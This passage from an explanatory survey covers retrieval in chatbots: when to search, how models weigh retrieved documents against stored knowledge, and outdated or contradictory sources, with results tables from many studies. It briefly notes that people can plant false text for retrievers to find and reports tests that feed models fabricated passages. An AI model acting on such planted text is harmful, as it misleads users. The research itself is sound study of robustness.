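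ChatGPT already seemed to use something similar to decide when to search. Pletenev and colleagues entered 400 of the questions into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, and recorded when it searched. Searching correlated at 0.66 and 0.77 with the two measures of changeability (the linguists' labels and the classifier's predictions), but at most 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty.

This approach suits "Who is the president of Venezuela?", which methods based on popularity or uncertainty would tend to miss. It is less suited to a question about why US forces captured Maduro. The capture happened once and will not change, so a classifier could treat the question like one about the French Revolution. Pletenev and colleagues found that their classifier performed poorly on questions about recent years because it lacked the current date. Classification can also depend on the missing fact itself.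 For example, the number of books by an author may grow if the author is alive, but the classifier may not have that information.

An answer that can change may still be current. Used alone, the classifier's prediction was no better than guessing at telling Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers from its wrong ones. The classifier can identify questions worth checking, but most of those checks will confirm the model's answer.

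### The cost of always searching

If deciding is so difficult, a chatbot could search every time. The table shows how this affected small models in Wang and colleagues' tests. Accuracy is measured by exact match, and delay is the extra seconds per question compared with never searching.

| Test and model | Never search (%) | Always search (%) | TARG (%) | Share of questions TARG searched | Delay, always | Delay, TARG |
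|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 20.0 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 12.4% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 24.8 | 36.6 | 10.8% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.8 | 48.6 | 57.6 | 0.8% | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8 | 67.6 | 83.8 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.02 |

Always searching was slower and less accurate in every row. But TARG's lead over never searching can't all come from choosing the right questions to search for, so something else must differ between the runs. On TriviaQA it searched for 0.1% of questions, which could raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points, yet the score rose by 3. On Natural Questions the limit is 0.8 points and the gain was 3.8. Searching could explain the PopQA gains, since TARG searched for more than a tenth of those questions.

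Searching every time does not necessarily lower accuracy. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) also tested Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, and its accuracy rose from 44.6% without searching to 49.6% with a search every time. They used BM25 instead of an embedding retriever and scored answers more leniently, while Wang and colleagues had indexed only part of Wikipedia. So how much constant searching hurts accuracy depends heavily on the search system.

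Marina and colleagues also calculated that perfect decisions about when to search would score 60.8%, with searches for 55% of the questions. No real trigger could reach this score, because the calculation picks whichever of two answers is correct and so benefits from lucky guesses. Still, the best trigger they tested scored only 51.2%, and one based on page views scored 49.8% while searching for 92% of the questions.

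Searching also makes models less willing to admit that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. To compare costs, they counted each generated token as 1, each input token as 0.25 and each search as 500, and divided the total by the number of correct responses:

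cost per correct response = Σ (generated + 0.25 × input + 500 × searches) / number correct

This doubled from 382 to 765. For o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, the first search greatly improved accuracy. Accuracy stopped improving at about seven searches, while the cost kept rising.

These figures probably understate the value of searching for facts that have changed. For the six models tested, replacing the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered accuracy on answerable questions only from 71.4% to 71.1%, so few answers can have depended on recent events.

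Xie and colleagues' simplest remedy was to tell the models that declining is a valid response. The share of unanswerable questions the models correctly declined rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. When a question is about breaking news, however, a model may mistake the unfamiliar event for a false premise, and the same instruction could then make it more likely to reject the question without searching.

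## What models do when a document contradicts them

Finding the right article helps only if the model uses it. Suppose a search returns the July report that Andy Burnham has become prime minister, but the model's stored knowledge is that Keir Starmer still holds the office. The context-following rate is the share of such conflicts in which the model gives the answer in the supplied text. The results of two widely cited experiments seem to conflict on whether this rate is low or high.

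### Swapped names

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions paired with passages that answer them and replaced the answer throughout each passage with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

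The models were versions of T5, which Longpre and colleagues had trained to answer questions from a passage. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and then measured how often it kept that answer after the swap:

memorization ratio = stored answers / (stored answers + answers from the passage)

A model trained on Natural Questions kept its old answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, up to 75%. These percentages exclude replies that matched neither the old answer nor the new one. The first model rarely gave the new name more than half the time, and many of its other replies matched neither answer. For example, after reading that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", it translated the phrase as "the oiled bird" (the right answer is "the crazy chicken").

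These figures depend heavily on which questions the model had been trained on. For the Natural Questions model, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on training questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. So when the model gave its original answer instead of the document's, it was mostly an answer it had recently been trained to give.

On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% with 60 million weights to at least 50% with 11 billion. This suggested that larger models might ignore documents even more. Longpre and colleagues almost removed the problem by adding swapped passages to the training data, but that changes the model's weights.

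### Fluent counter-evidence

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, with contradictions that read like ordinary text. They built them as follows:

1. The model answers a question from PopQA or StrategyQA without any evidence and writes an explanation.
2. ChatGPT writes a passage that supports a different answer.
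3. An entailment model checks that each text supports its own answer.
4. The model answers again with its own explanation as the only evidence. If its answer changes, the question is out, because the stored belief was not firm.
5. The model reads the contradicting passage and chooses between its stored answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

One of these passages named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing a royal palace there and a government website as support. Most models gave the answers in such passages. When given two of them and no opposing evidence, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% on PopQA and GPT-4 had 8.9%. The highest ratio among the eight models was 15.8%, for Google's PaLM 2.

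ChatGPT and T5 are very different models, so this comparison alone can't show that the writing caused the different results. Xie and colleagues therefore tested name swaps on the models in their study, which mostly kept their stored answers, especially the three closed models. The swap changed one name in the model's own explanation, so the rest of the text still supported the old answer. One altered sentence called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument. Keeping the old answer may be a sensible response to such inconsistent text.

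A later test supports the explanation that coherence matters. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models, with up to 32 billion weights, on short false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". It then replaced each statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that made the same claim. The longer passages raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by 0.01 to 0.57, with a median of 0.19.

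Other features of the prompt mattered just as much. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which the model followed the statement from 29% to 93%, but the same paragraph lowered that rate in several other models. A context-following rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another, even in the same model.

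### Evidence on both sides

A search often returns several pages that disagree, like the June photograph caption and the July article. Xie and colleagues simulated this by giving models different mixes of passages that supported or contradicted their stored answer. The table shows the memorization ratio on PopQA as a percentage.

| Passages for the stored answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
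|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 |

All three models tended to side with the majority, but GPT-4 kept its stored answer half the time even when two of three passages contradicted it. With one passage on each side, it kept about 80% of its answers about the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Familiar wording may explain some of the preference, since the model had written the supporting explanation itself.

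When Xie and colleagues cut the contradicting passage down to a bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer in 18.8% of cases, down from 56.7%. Cutting down the passage that supported the model's original answer changed almost nothing. The order of the passages also mattered for some models. Llama 2 7B had a memorization ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last, while the order made almost no difference for GPT-4.

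Even a passage that doesn't contradict a model's stored answer can keep the model from giving it. When given only one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its stored answer 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time, even though step 4 had removed the questions on which its belief was weak.

### Three conditions on the same questions

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argued that experiments like these produce different results partly because they put models in different situations. To compare the situations directly, Jeripity Venkata tested three closed models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two open ones (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) on 450 PopQA questions. The questions formed three equal groups based on how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

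Each contradicting document was a single confident sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The director was Gus Trikonis.) The study made 9,970 calls to the models:

- 2,250 calls asked the questions with no document, to record each model's own answer.
- 2,250 put the false sentence before the question, with no reminder of that answer.
- 2,250 did the same but opened with "You said", followed by the model's answer.
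- 2,220 used a conversation in which the model's answer appeared as its own earlier reply, and the false sentence came afterwards. (Six questions with implausible false answers were left out.)
- 1,000 used 100 of the questions to test instructions about which source to trust.

The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence, in %.

| Model | Document alone | Reminder in the same message | Own earlier reply in the conversation | Instruction to use its own knowledge |
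|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When given the document alone, four of the five models followed it almost every time. A document evidently doesn't have to be long or detailed for these models to follow it, as long as nothing else in the prompt contradicts it.

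After committing to an answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document about 14 points less often, while Gemini hardly changed. DeepSeek's rate fell the most, but a quarter of its replies in the conversation gave neither its original answer nor the document's, so it kept its original answer only about a fifth of the time. The reminder in the same message had little effect on GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the closed models treat such a reminder as information from the user rather than as their own commitment.

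Models resisted more on popular facts. In the conversation, Claude followed the false sentence on 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. For Llama, the rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%. The study fitted this relationship for each model separately:

ln(odds of following) = a + b × ln(page views + 1)

The estimates of b lay between −0.38 and −0.50, so doubling a subject's page views cut the odds of following by roughly a quarter. Gemini's estimate was the least certain, and its rate barely differed between the groups. (The paper's discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's rate for popular facts as 94.6%, but that is its rate for obscure ones. For popular facts it was 71.0%.)

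Popularity doesn't have this effect in every model. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated a country's popularity by how often its name occurs in general text, and found the effect in 17 of their 31 models. It was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, perhaps because they were trained on so much text that they store even rare facts firmly.

Some of the resistance reflects real knowledge. When the prompt included Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but on only 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no clear difference.

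Instructions had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, every model followed the false sentence every time. When told that the document might contain errors and to answer from their own knowledge, the models followed it between 6% and 71% of the time. The three closed models obeyed this second instruction far better than the two open ones.

The study has important limits. It has one author, all the contradictions are invented, and most of the questions are about stable facts such as who directed a film. It therefore measures how readily models accept a false statement, which may differ from how readily they accept a real update. Besides the commitment, the conversation added a warning that the document-only prompt lacked, because the message introducing the document began with "New source disagrees". Some of the drop may come from that warning and not from the commitment.

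The study also did not test whether fluent writing matters. It took that explanation from the earlier experiments, which it summarizes by saying that models kept their stored answer 47% of the time in Longpre and colleagues' test and followed the document 96% of the time in Xie and colleagues' test. The 96% figure matches ChatGPT's result, but the single 47% figure does not show that the rate in Longpre and colleagues' test ranged from almost never to three quarters of the time.

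### The cost of drafting first

The model writes its draft in post-hoc correction, and its tentative answers in MeLLo, before it receives the evidence. If Jeripity Venkata's results carry over, this order makes the model most resistant to the evidence. Resistance should be greatest for well-known facts, such as who leads the United Kingdom.

This is an inference, because the study did not test any correction system. A correction prompt usually includes an instruction to look for errors, which could easily outweigh the effect of the model committing to an answer first.

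*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports the nearest direct test. A model answered a question, received advice and then answered again. Averaged over all kinds of advice, it changed its answer 17.2% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when that answer was hidden. Simple copying does not seem to explain this, because the model changed the displayed answer more often when it was wrong. This comparison isolates the effect of seeing the first answer better than the conversation test, but it uses advice rather than a retrieved document.

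Diehl and Lim got better results when the model answered in a fresh call, which suggests the same thing, although a fresh call removes any faulty reasoning along with the old answer.

A correction system could therefore use the draft to write its search queries and then hide it before the model answers again. Verify-and-Edit does part of this by dropping the old final answer. RARR can't, because its purpose is to preserve the draft. Hiding the draft may also remove some protection against bad evidence, if models resist contradicting documents most when they are right.

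The effect is limited. Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the document about 85% of the time after committing to an answer, and CRITIC improved its answers even though it drafts them first.

### Facts that change

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that models especially resist evidence about facts that change. This is a serious problem because retrieval is most needed for these facts. They suggested that training text contains several versions of a changeable fact, which compete in the weights, so a document has to override more than one stored answer.

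They sorted 5,689 questions into static, changeable and disputed facts. They labelled a fact changeable if Wikidata's records showed more than one edit to it, and took the disputed facts from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects. For the first two groups, they paired each question with a Wikipedia passage and made a second version with a similar but wrong answer. They then tested three models with about 7 billion weights and counted how often a passage changed the model's answer to match its own:

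| Model | Static facts (%) | Changeable facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 78.4 | 61.0 |
| Mistral | 70.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2 | 61.5 | 44.8 |

The number of edits also best predicted how far a passage shifted a model's answers, with a correlation of −0.27. Popularity had a correlation of 0.10, and a measure of the model's uncertainty had almost none.

However, most of the gap in the table between changeable and static facts came from replies that matched neither the old answer nor the passage. Llama 2 repeated its original answer in 9.4% of cases involving changeable facts, compared with 6.2% for static facts.

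MuLan, a test from the same year by Fierro and colleagues, led to the opposite conclusion. It classifies facts by relation, so a fact counts as changeable if its relation can have different correct answers at different times. Models accepted new answers more readily for changeable facts than for fixed ones.

*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both studies' results, then applied each study's method to the other's questions. MuLan's changeable facts were still easier to update under DynamicQA's method. With Llama 2 Chat, a passage changed the answer for 79.5% of the changeable facts and 70.4% of the fixed ones. DynamicQA's result was less consistent, holding for some models but not others. Model size also mattered, since among three sizes of Gemma 3, MuLan's changeable facts were clearly easier to update only in the middle one.

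Much of the disagreement probably comes from what counts as changeable. Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of DynamicQA's 2,495 changeable facts had only two edits, which could just be a correction or a different spelling. Some of the questions ask who directed a film, which doesn't change. DynamicQA also rarely tested firm beliefs. After Dey and colleagues fixed a scoring error, the three original models answered only 12 to 23% of the static and changeable questions correctly without a passage.

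Jeripity Venkata also counted Wikidata edits and found that they did not predict resistance after controlling for popularity. But the count included all edits to a subject's entry, not just those to the fact in question, and most of the facts were stable.

Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, repeats the conclusion that context is less likely to override a model's knowledge of changeable facts. Augenstein co-wrote DynamicQA, so this is not independent support. The paper also describes how Augenstein's group collected real claims and the evidence a search finds for them, and compared these with artificial tests. Contradictions were rarer in the real evidence, and models rejected it less often than artificial tests suggest. Models made more use of fact-checking articles, probably because these are direct and assertive,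 and less use of long documents.

Dey and colleagues consider the question open. MuLan's definition is more relevant to an outdated fact like the name of the prime minister, and under it there is little sign of special resistance.

### Attention heads that change roles

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some of these are "memory heads", which promote stored facts, and others are "context heads", which promote information in the prompt. If that were right, an operator with access to a model's internals could make it follow documents by switching off its memory heads.

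Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the heads don't have such fixed roles. They gave Gemma 2B false statements about capital cities, either as one sentence or as a coherent passage, and switched off one head at a time. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer with the single sentence. With the coherent passage, removing two of those four lowered that probability instead, by 13 and 17 points, so in that prompt the two heads had been favouring the document's answer.

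The reason is that a head works on the output of earlier layers, which changes with the prompt. Li and colleagues also show in a simplified mathematical model that ordinary training tends to produce single heads that both recall stored knowledge and use context.

Adding more interventions can weaken their combined effect, because changing an early head alters the input of later ones, which may then behave differently. With coherent passages, the model gave the stored answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

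Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, runs the model twice to reduce this problem. It selects attention heads that have a consistent effect across several kinds of conflict, saves their outputs in the first run and adds scaled copies in the second. It can push a model towards either its stored knowledge or the document.

Research on attention heads more generally has run into the same difficulty. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes heads that affect a model's output and contain readable information about its task. But copying a head's internal state into a different prompt had no effect, pushed the answer the wrong way or worked no better than a control. A head's effect in one prompt is therefore weak evidence about its role in others.

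A model's weights can also hold two conflicting versions of a fact. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied this in *Where Knowledge Collides* by training four small models on invented biographies, some of which gave the same person two different universities or employers. For comparison, they trained copies of the models without the contradictions. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew more certain of an answer through the middle layers. From about layer 40, the copy trained on contradictions became less certain, while the other continued to settle on its answer. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

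Pham and colleagues then tried to change the contradictory model's answer by copying in the output of single attention layers from the consistent model. Copying the best layer changed the answer in 21 to 67% of cases with the invented biographies, depending on the model, but in only 14 to 43% with facts from DynamicQA. Attention heads devoted to just one of the competing facts were much rarer in the DynamicQA conflicts, which left fewer clear targets. The researchers found no single circuit that handles all conflicts.

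## When the retrieved text is wrong or out of date: the ClashEval experiment

A model that readily accepts the July article about Andy Burnham will probably accept a false article too. In May 2024, Google's AI search told users to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Both answers agreed with the pages it had retrieved, which were a joke on a forum and a satirical article (Pham Van and Tran, *Don't Pick a Winner*, 2026). *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models adopt an error from a document when they can answer correctly without the document.

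### Errors from subtle to absurd

Wu and colleagues collected nearly 1,300 questions, each with a document that contained the answer. The questions covered drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and years, names and places from Wikipedia. They then altered the answer in each document by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They replaced names and places with ordinary, odd or absurd alternatives, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

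Six models answered each question first without a document and then with one. The table covers the cases in which either the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both.

| Model (2024 versions) | Own answer right: adopted the document's error (%) | Own answer right: kept it (%) | Own answer wrong: accepted the document's correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
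| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

These models are several generations old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But GPT-4o adopted errors about twice as often as Claude Opus, even though the two accepted corrections equally often. This suggests that a model can resist errors better without becoming worse at accepting corrections.

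The further a document's figure was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. For example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg from the original document and 45 mg, a 50% overdose, from an altered one, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Models also followed the document less when they were more confident in the answer they gave without it, measured by the average probability of that answer's tokens. For each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability, they followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. By contrast, when a false sentence was the only evidence, Jeripity Venkata found little difference between obscure and well-known facts in four of the five models.

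### Choosing the more confident answer

Wu and colleagues used the model's confidence to choose between two answers, one given without the document and one with it. The system returns the answer with the higher average token probability. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%, counting only cases in which the document or the model's answer without it was right.

Comparing raw probabilities favours the document, because answers given with a document in the prompt tend to have high probabilities whether or not the document is right. An improved version therefore compares percentiles. Suppose an unaided answer has a probability of 0.80, higher than 70% of unaided answers, and the answer given with the document has a probability of 0.95, higher than only 40% of answers given with a document. The second answer has the higher probability, but the percentile rule picks the unaided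 answer because it ranks higher among answers of its own type. This rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.4%.

With this rule, GPT-4o adopted about two thirds fewer errors from documents, but it rejected correct documents in favour of its own wrong answer about four times as often. The rule still improved accuracy in ClashEval because most of the documents were wrong, but it could lower accuracy when most documents are correct. It also needs token probabilities, and it would keep an outdated answer that the model gives confidently.

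### Newer models, and a check that backfired

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, though not the newest. They had Gemini 3 Flash write a fluent false passage for each of 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' knowledge cutoffs. In the basic prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be wrong and told it to give the answer it believed. In a second prompt, they told the model that its own knowledge took precedence and that a contradicting passage was probably wrong. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

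| Model | Facts it could answer alone, basic prompt (%) | Facts it could not answer alone, basic prompt (%) | Facts it could answer alone, own knowledge first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 53.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 76.4 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 91.6 | 29.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 92.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1 | 94.0 | 53.5 |

Putting the model's own knowledge first changed accuracy on true passages by less than one point. ClashEval's standard prompt included no warning about errors, so comparing scores from the two studies doesn't measure how much models have improved.

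Telling a model to check the passage made results worse when the prompt also told it to base its answer mainly on the passage. Across all the older questions, the share of false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini. GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages also fell, from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. In a follow-up on 902 newer questions, telling models to prioritize the passage, without telling them to check it, raised the share of false answers in all five models, so this instruction probably caused the increase. However, the prompts also differed in other wording, and language models both wrote the passages and judged the answers.

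More recent models can still be misled. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports a "Reality Rate", which is apparently the share of answers that were true, out of those that matched either the truth or the misleading prompt. It was 55% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, and 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the paper's experiments on smaller models, the harm came mainly from misleading worked examples, so these rates may not hold for retrieved documents.

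### When following the document pays

Suppose documents are right 80% of the time, and a model's stored answer is right for 40% of obscure facts, 95% of well-known facts and none of the facts that changed after its knowledge cutoff. These rates are invented, and the table assumes that the model and the documents make errors independently. The last three columns give the percentage of questions in each case.

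| Stored answer | Document | Effect of following the document | Obscure facts | Well-known facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Stays right | 32 | 76 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Corrects the answer | 48 | 4 | 80 |
| Right | Wrong | Spoils the answer | 8 | 19 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Stays wrong | 12 | 1 | 20 |

A model that always follows the document scores 80% in every column. That is a gain of 40 points on obscure facts and 80 on changed facts, but a loss of 15 on well-known ones. In general:

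change in accuracy = corrected − spoiled = e − m

Here e is the share of documents that are right, and m is the share of stored answers that are right. The formula holds even if the errors are not independent.

Real models follow documents only some of the time. At the rates ClashEval reports for GPT-4o, documents would correct 3.6% of the answers about well-known facts and change another 12.8% from right to wrong, lowering accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

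Pham Van and Tran prove a more general version. If π is the share of documents that are right, any fixed rule for choosing between document and memory has the expected score

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) is its score when all documents are right and S(0) its score when all are wrong. Plotted against π, this is a straight line. "Always follow" is best when documents are nearly always right and "always ignore" may be best when they are nearly always wrong, so a system that adjusts to π can do at least as well as any fixed rule everywhere.

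Their own system lets the operator state π. It was trained on data in which one document in four was right (odds of 1 to 3). If the operator states that 90% are right (odds of 9 to 1), the system multiplies the odds of each answer taken from a document by 27. This raises a probability of 10% to 75%. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 50% and otherwise declines to answer.

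The frozen model also lists what it knows about the supplied facts before it answers. To test this, Pham Van and Tran gave Qwen3.5-35B questions it could answer alone, but put wrong facts from a knowledge graph in the prompt. The model answered 8.2% correctly with an ordinary prompt and 67.0% with the full system. However, the operator has to know roughly how often the documents are right.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

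Even a well-kept source contradicts itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and had a search agent look for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. The agent flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the 700 (99% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher, since the agent may have missed some contradictions.

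In one case, an article said François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a title in 1515, while a table elsewhere dated the title's creation 23 years earlier, to the year of his birth. The 3.3% is not an error rate, because the sampled fact may be the correct one in a contradictory pair. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, more than half involved numbers, and 23% of the total involved numbers that differed by one. About a tenth came from different definitions of a term.

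These contradictions also affect tests that researchers build from Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia content contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset. A system can therefore find evidence against such a claim and still be marked wrong for rejecting it.

The open web is less consistent. Pham Van and Tran cite a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues in which 57% of web queries returned contradictory paragraphs. People can also plant false text where a retrieval system is likely to find it.

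### Outdated passages beside current ones

Many conflicts arise because one page is older than another. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a test of such conflicts from monthly copies of Wikipedia between June and November 2024. One question is who holds the office of Master of the Horse in the British royal household. The answer was Lord de Mauley in the June copy and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy.

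The search engine held both old and new versions of each article. With ordinary BM25 ranking, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Ranking older documents lower reduced the share of questions with an outdated result to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

Ouyang and colleagues then chose the passages themselves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt also contained two irrelevant passages. The GPT-4o figures come from a smaller sample of 1,000 questions.

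| Model | Current passage (%) | Current and outdated passages (%) | Outdated passage only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 80.8 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 68.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2 | 53.7 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.8 | 78.7 | – |

Giving the model an outdated passage was worse than giving it no documents. Without documents, Llama 3.1 70B declined to answer 62% of the questions and got 29% wrong. With only an outdated passage and the two irrelevant ones, it got 81% wrong. The harm could be larger or smaller in practice, because the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same article and closely resembled the current ones.

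An outdated passage is often a true statement about an earlier time, which may make it hard to reject. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models with true passages that did not apply to the question, using questions the models could answer without a passage. These passages led the models to a particular wrong answer 29% of the time, compared with 75% for false passages on the right subject.

### Do dates in the prompt help?

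The prompts in HoH already included the current date, the date each document was last changed and an instruction to give an up-to-date answer. These dates did not solve the problem, although Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how much the dates helped.

Sorting the passages by date helped some models and harmed others. With both versions and two irrelevant passages in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.0% when the newest passage came first and 74.4% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the newest passage last, scoring 61.7% compared with 40.8% when it came first. The order made almost no difference to GPT-4o.

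The wrong kind of date can do a lot of harm. Software often records when it fetched a page, which doesn't show when the text was written. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date and an assigned fetch date. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. He was with the Columbus Blue Jackets in the version from August 2024 and the Boston Bruins in the one from July 2025.

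Oh and colleagues compared two conditions that differed only in the fetch dates given to the two versions of each page. In one, the newer version had a fetch date of 16 July and the older one 17 July. In the other, they swapped the dates. Across 595 pages, giving the older version the date that matched the question lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 points in five open models. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In a smaller test, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the models were told not to choose by fetch date.

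Stronger reasoning seems to help. In another comparison, the loss for Qwen3.5 35B fell from 30 to 11 points when it reasoned before answering. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages. For weaker models, it is probably safest to show the date of the text and leave out the fetch date.

### Answering, explaining or declining

Some disagreements have no single right answer. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) separates outdated information, such as old counts of known planets outside the solar system, from differences of opinion, such as whether unlimited holiday is a good policy. An answer should give the latest figure when some of the information is outdated, and describe both sides when opinions differ.

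Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, measure the disagreement before the main model answers. A smaller model reads each passage and divides a total belief of 1 between the possible answers and "undecided". The conflict between passages a and b is

K = Σ a(r) × b(s), over all pairs of different answers r and s

Suppose the June caption gives 0.8 to Victoria Starmer and the July article gives 0.8 to Marie-France van Heel, with 0.2 undecided in each. The conflict K is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The system can count all of this conflict as undecided. Adding the 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 that is undecided in both passages gives an undecided total of 0.68. Depending on this total, the main model answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines.

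On ambiguous questions from CRAG, a test of retrieval systems, Hossain and colleagues estimate that false answers fell from 45.3% with an earlier corrective system to 34.8%. But declining to answer would be a poor response to the two reports about the prime minister's wife, because their dates are enough to decide between them.

Models may already represent such conflicts internally without acting on them. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a simple classifier could detect from one layer of a model whether the retrieved evidence was sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. This worked in 16 models, but none of them handled contradictory evidence well in their answers.

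### Defer to the source, or weigh it?

The case for deferring to cited evidence is strongest for new facts. In FutureBench, six models working without a passage answered only 1 to 10% of questions about events after their cutoffs, so they had little knowledge to weigh against a document. A reader can also open a cited page and an editor can correct it, but nobody can inspect a fact stored in a model in the same way. In some settings, the document is the authority, as with a company's holiday policy.

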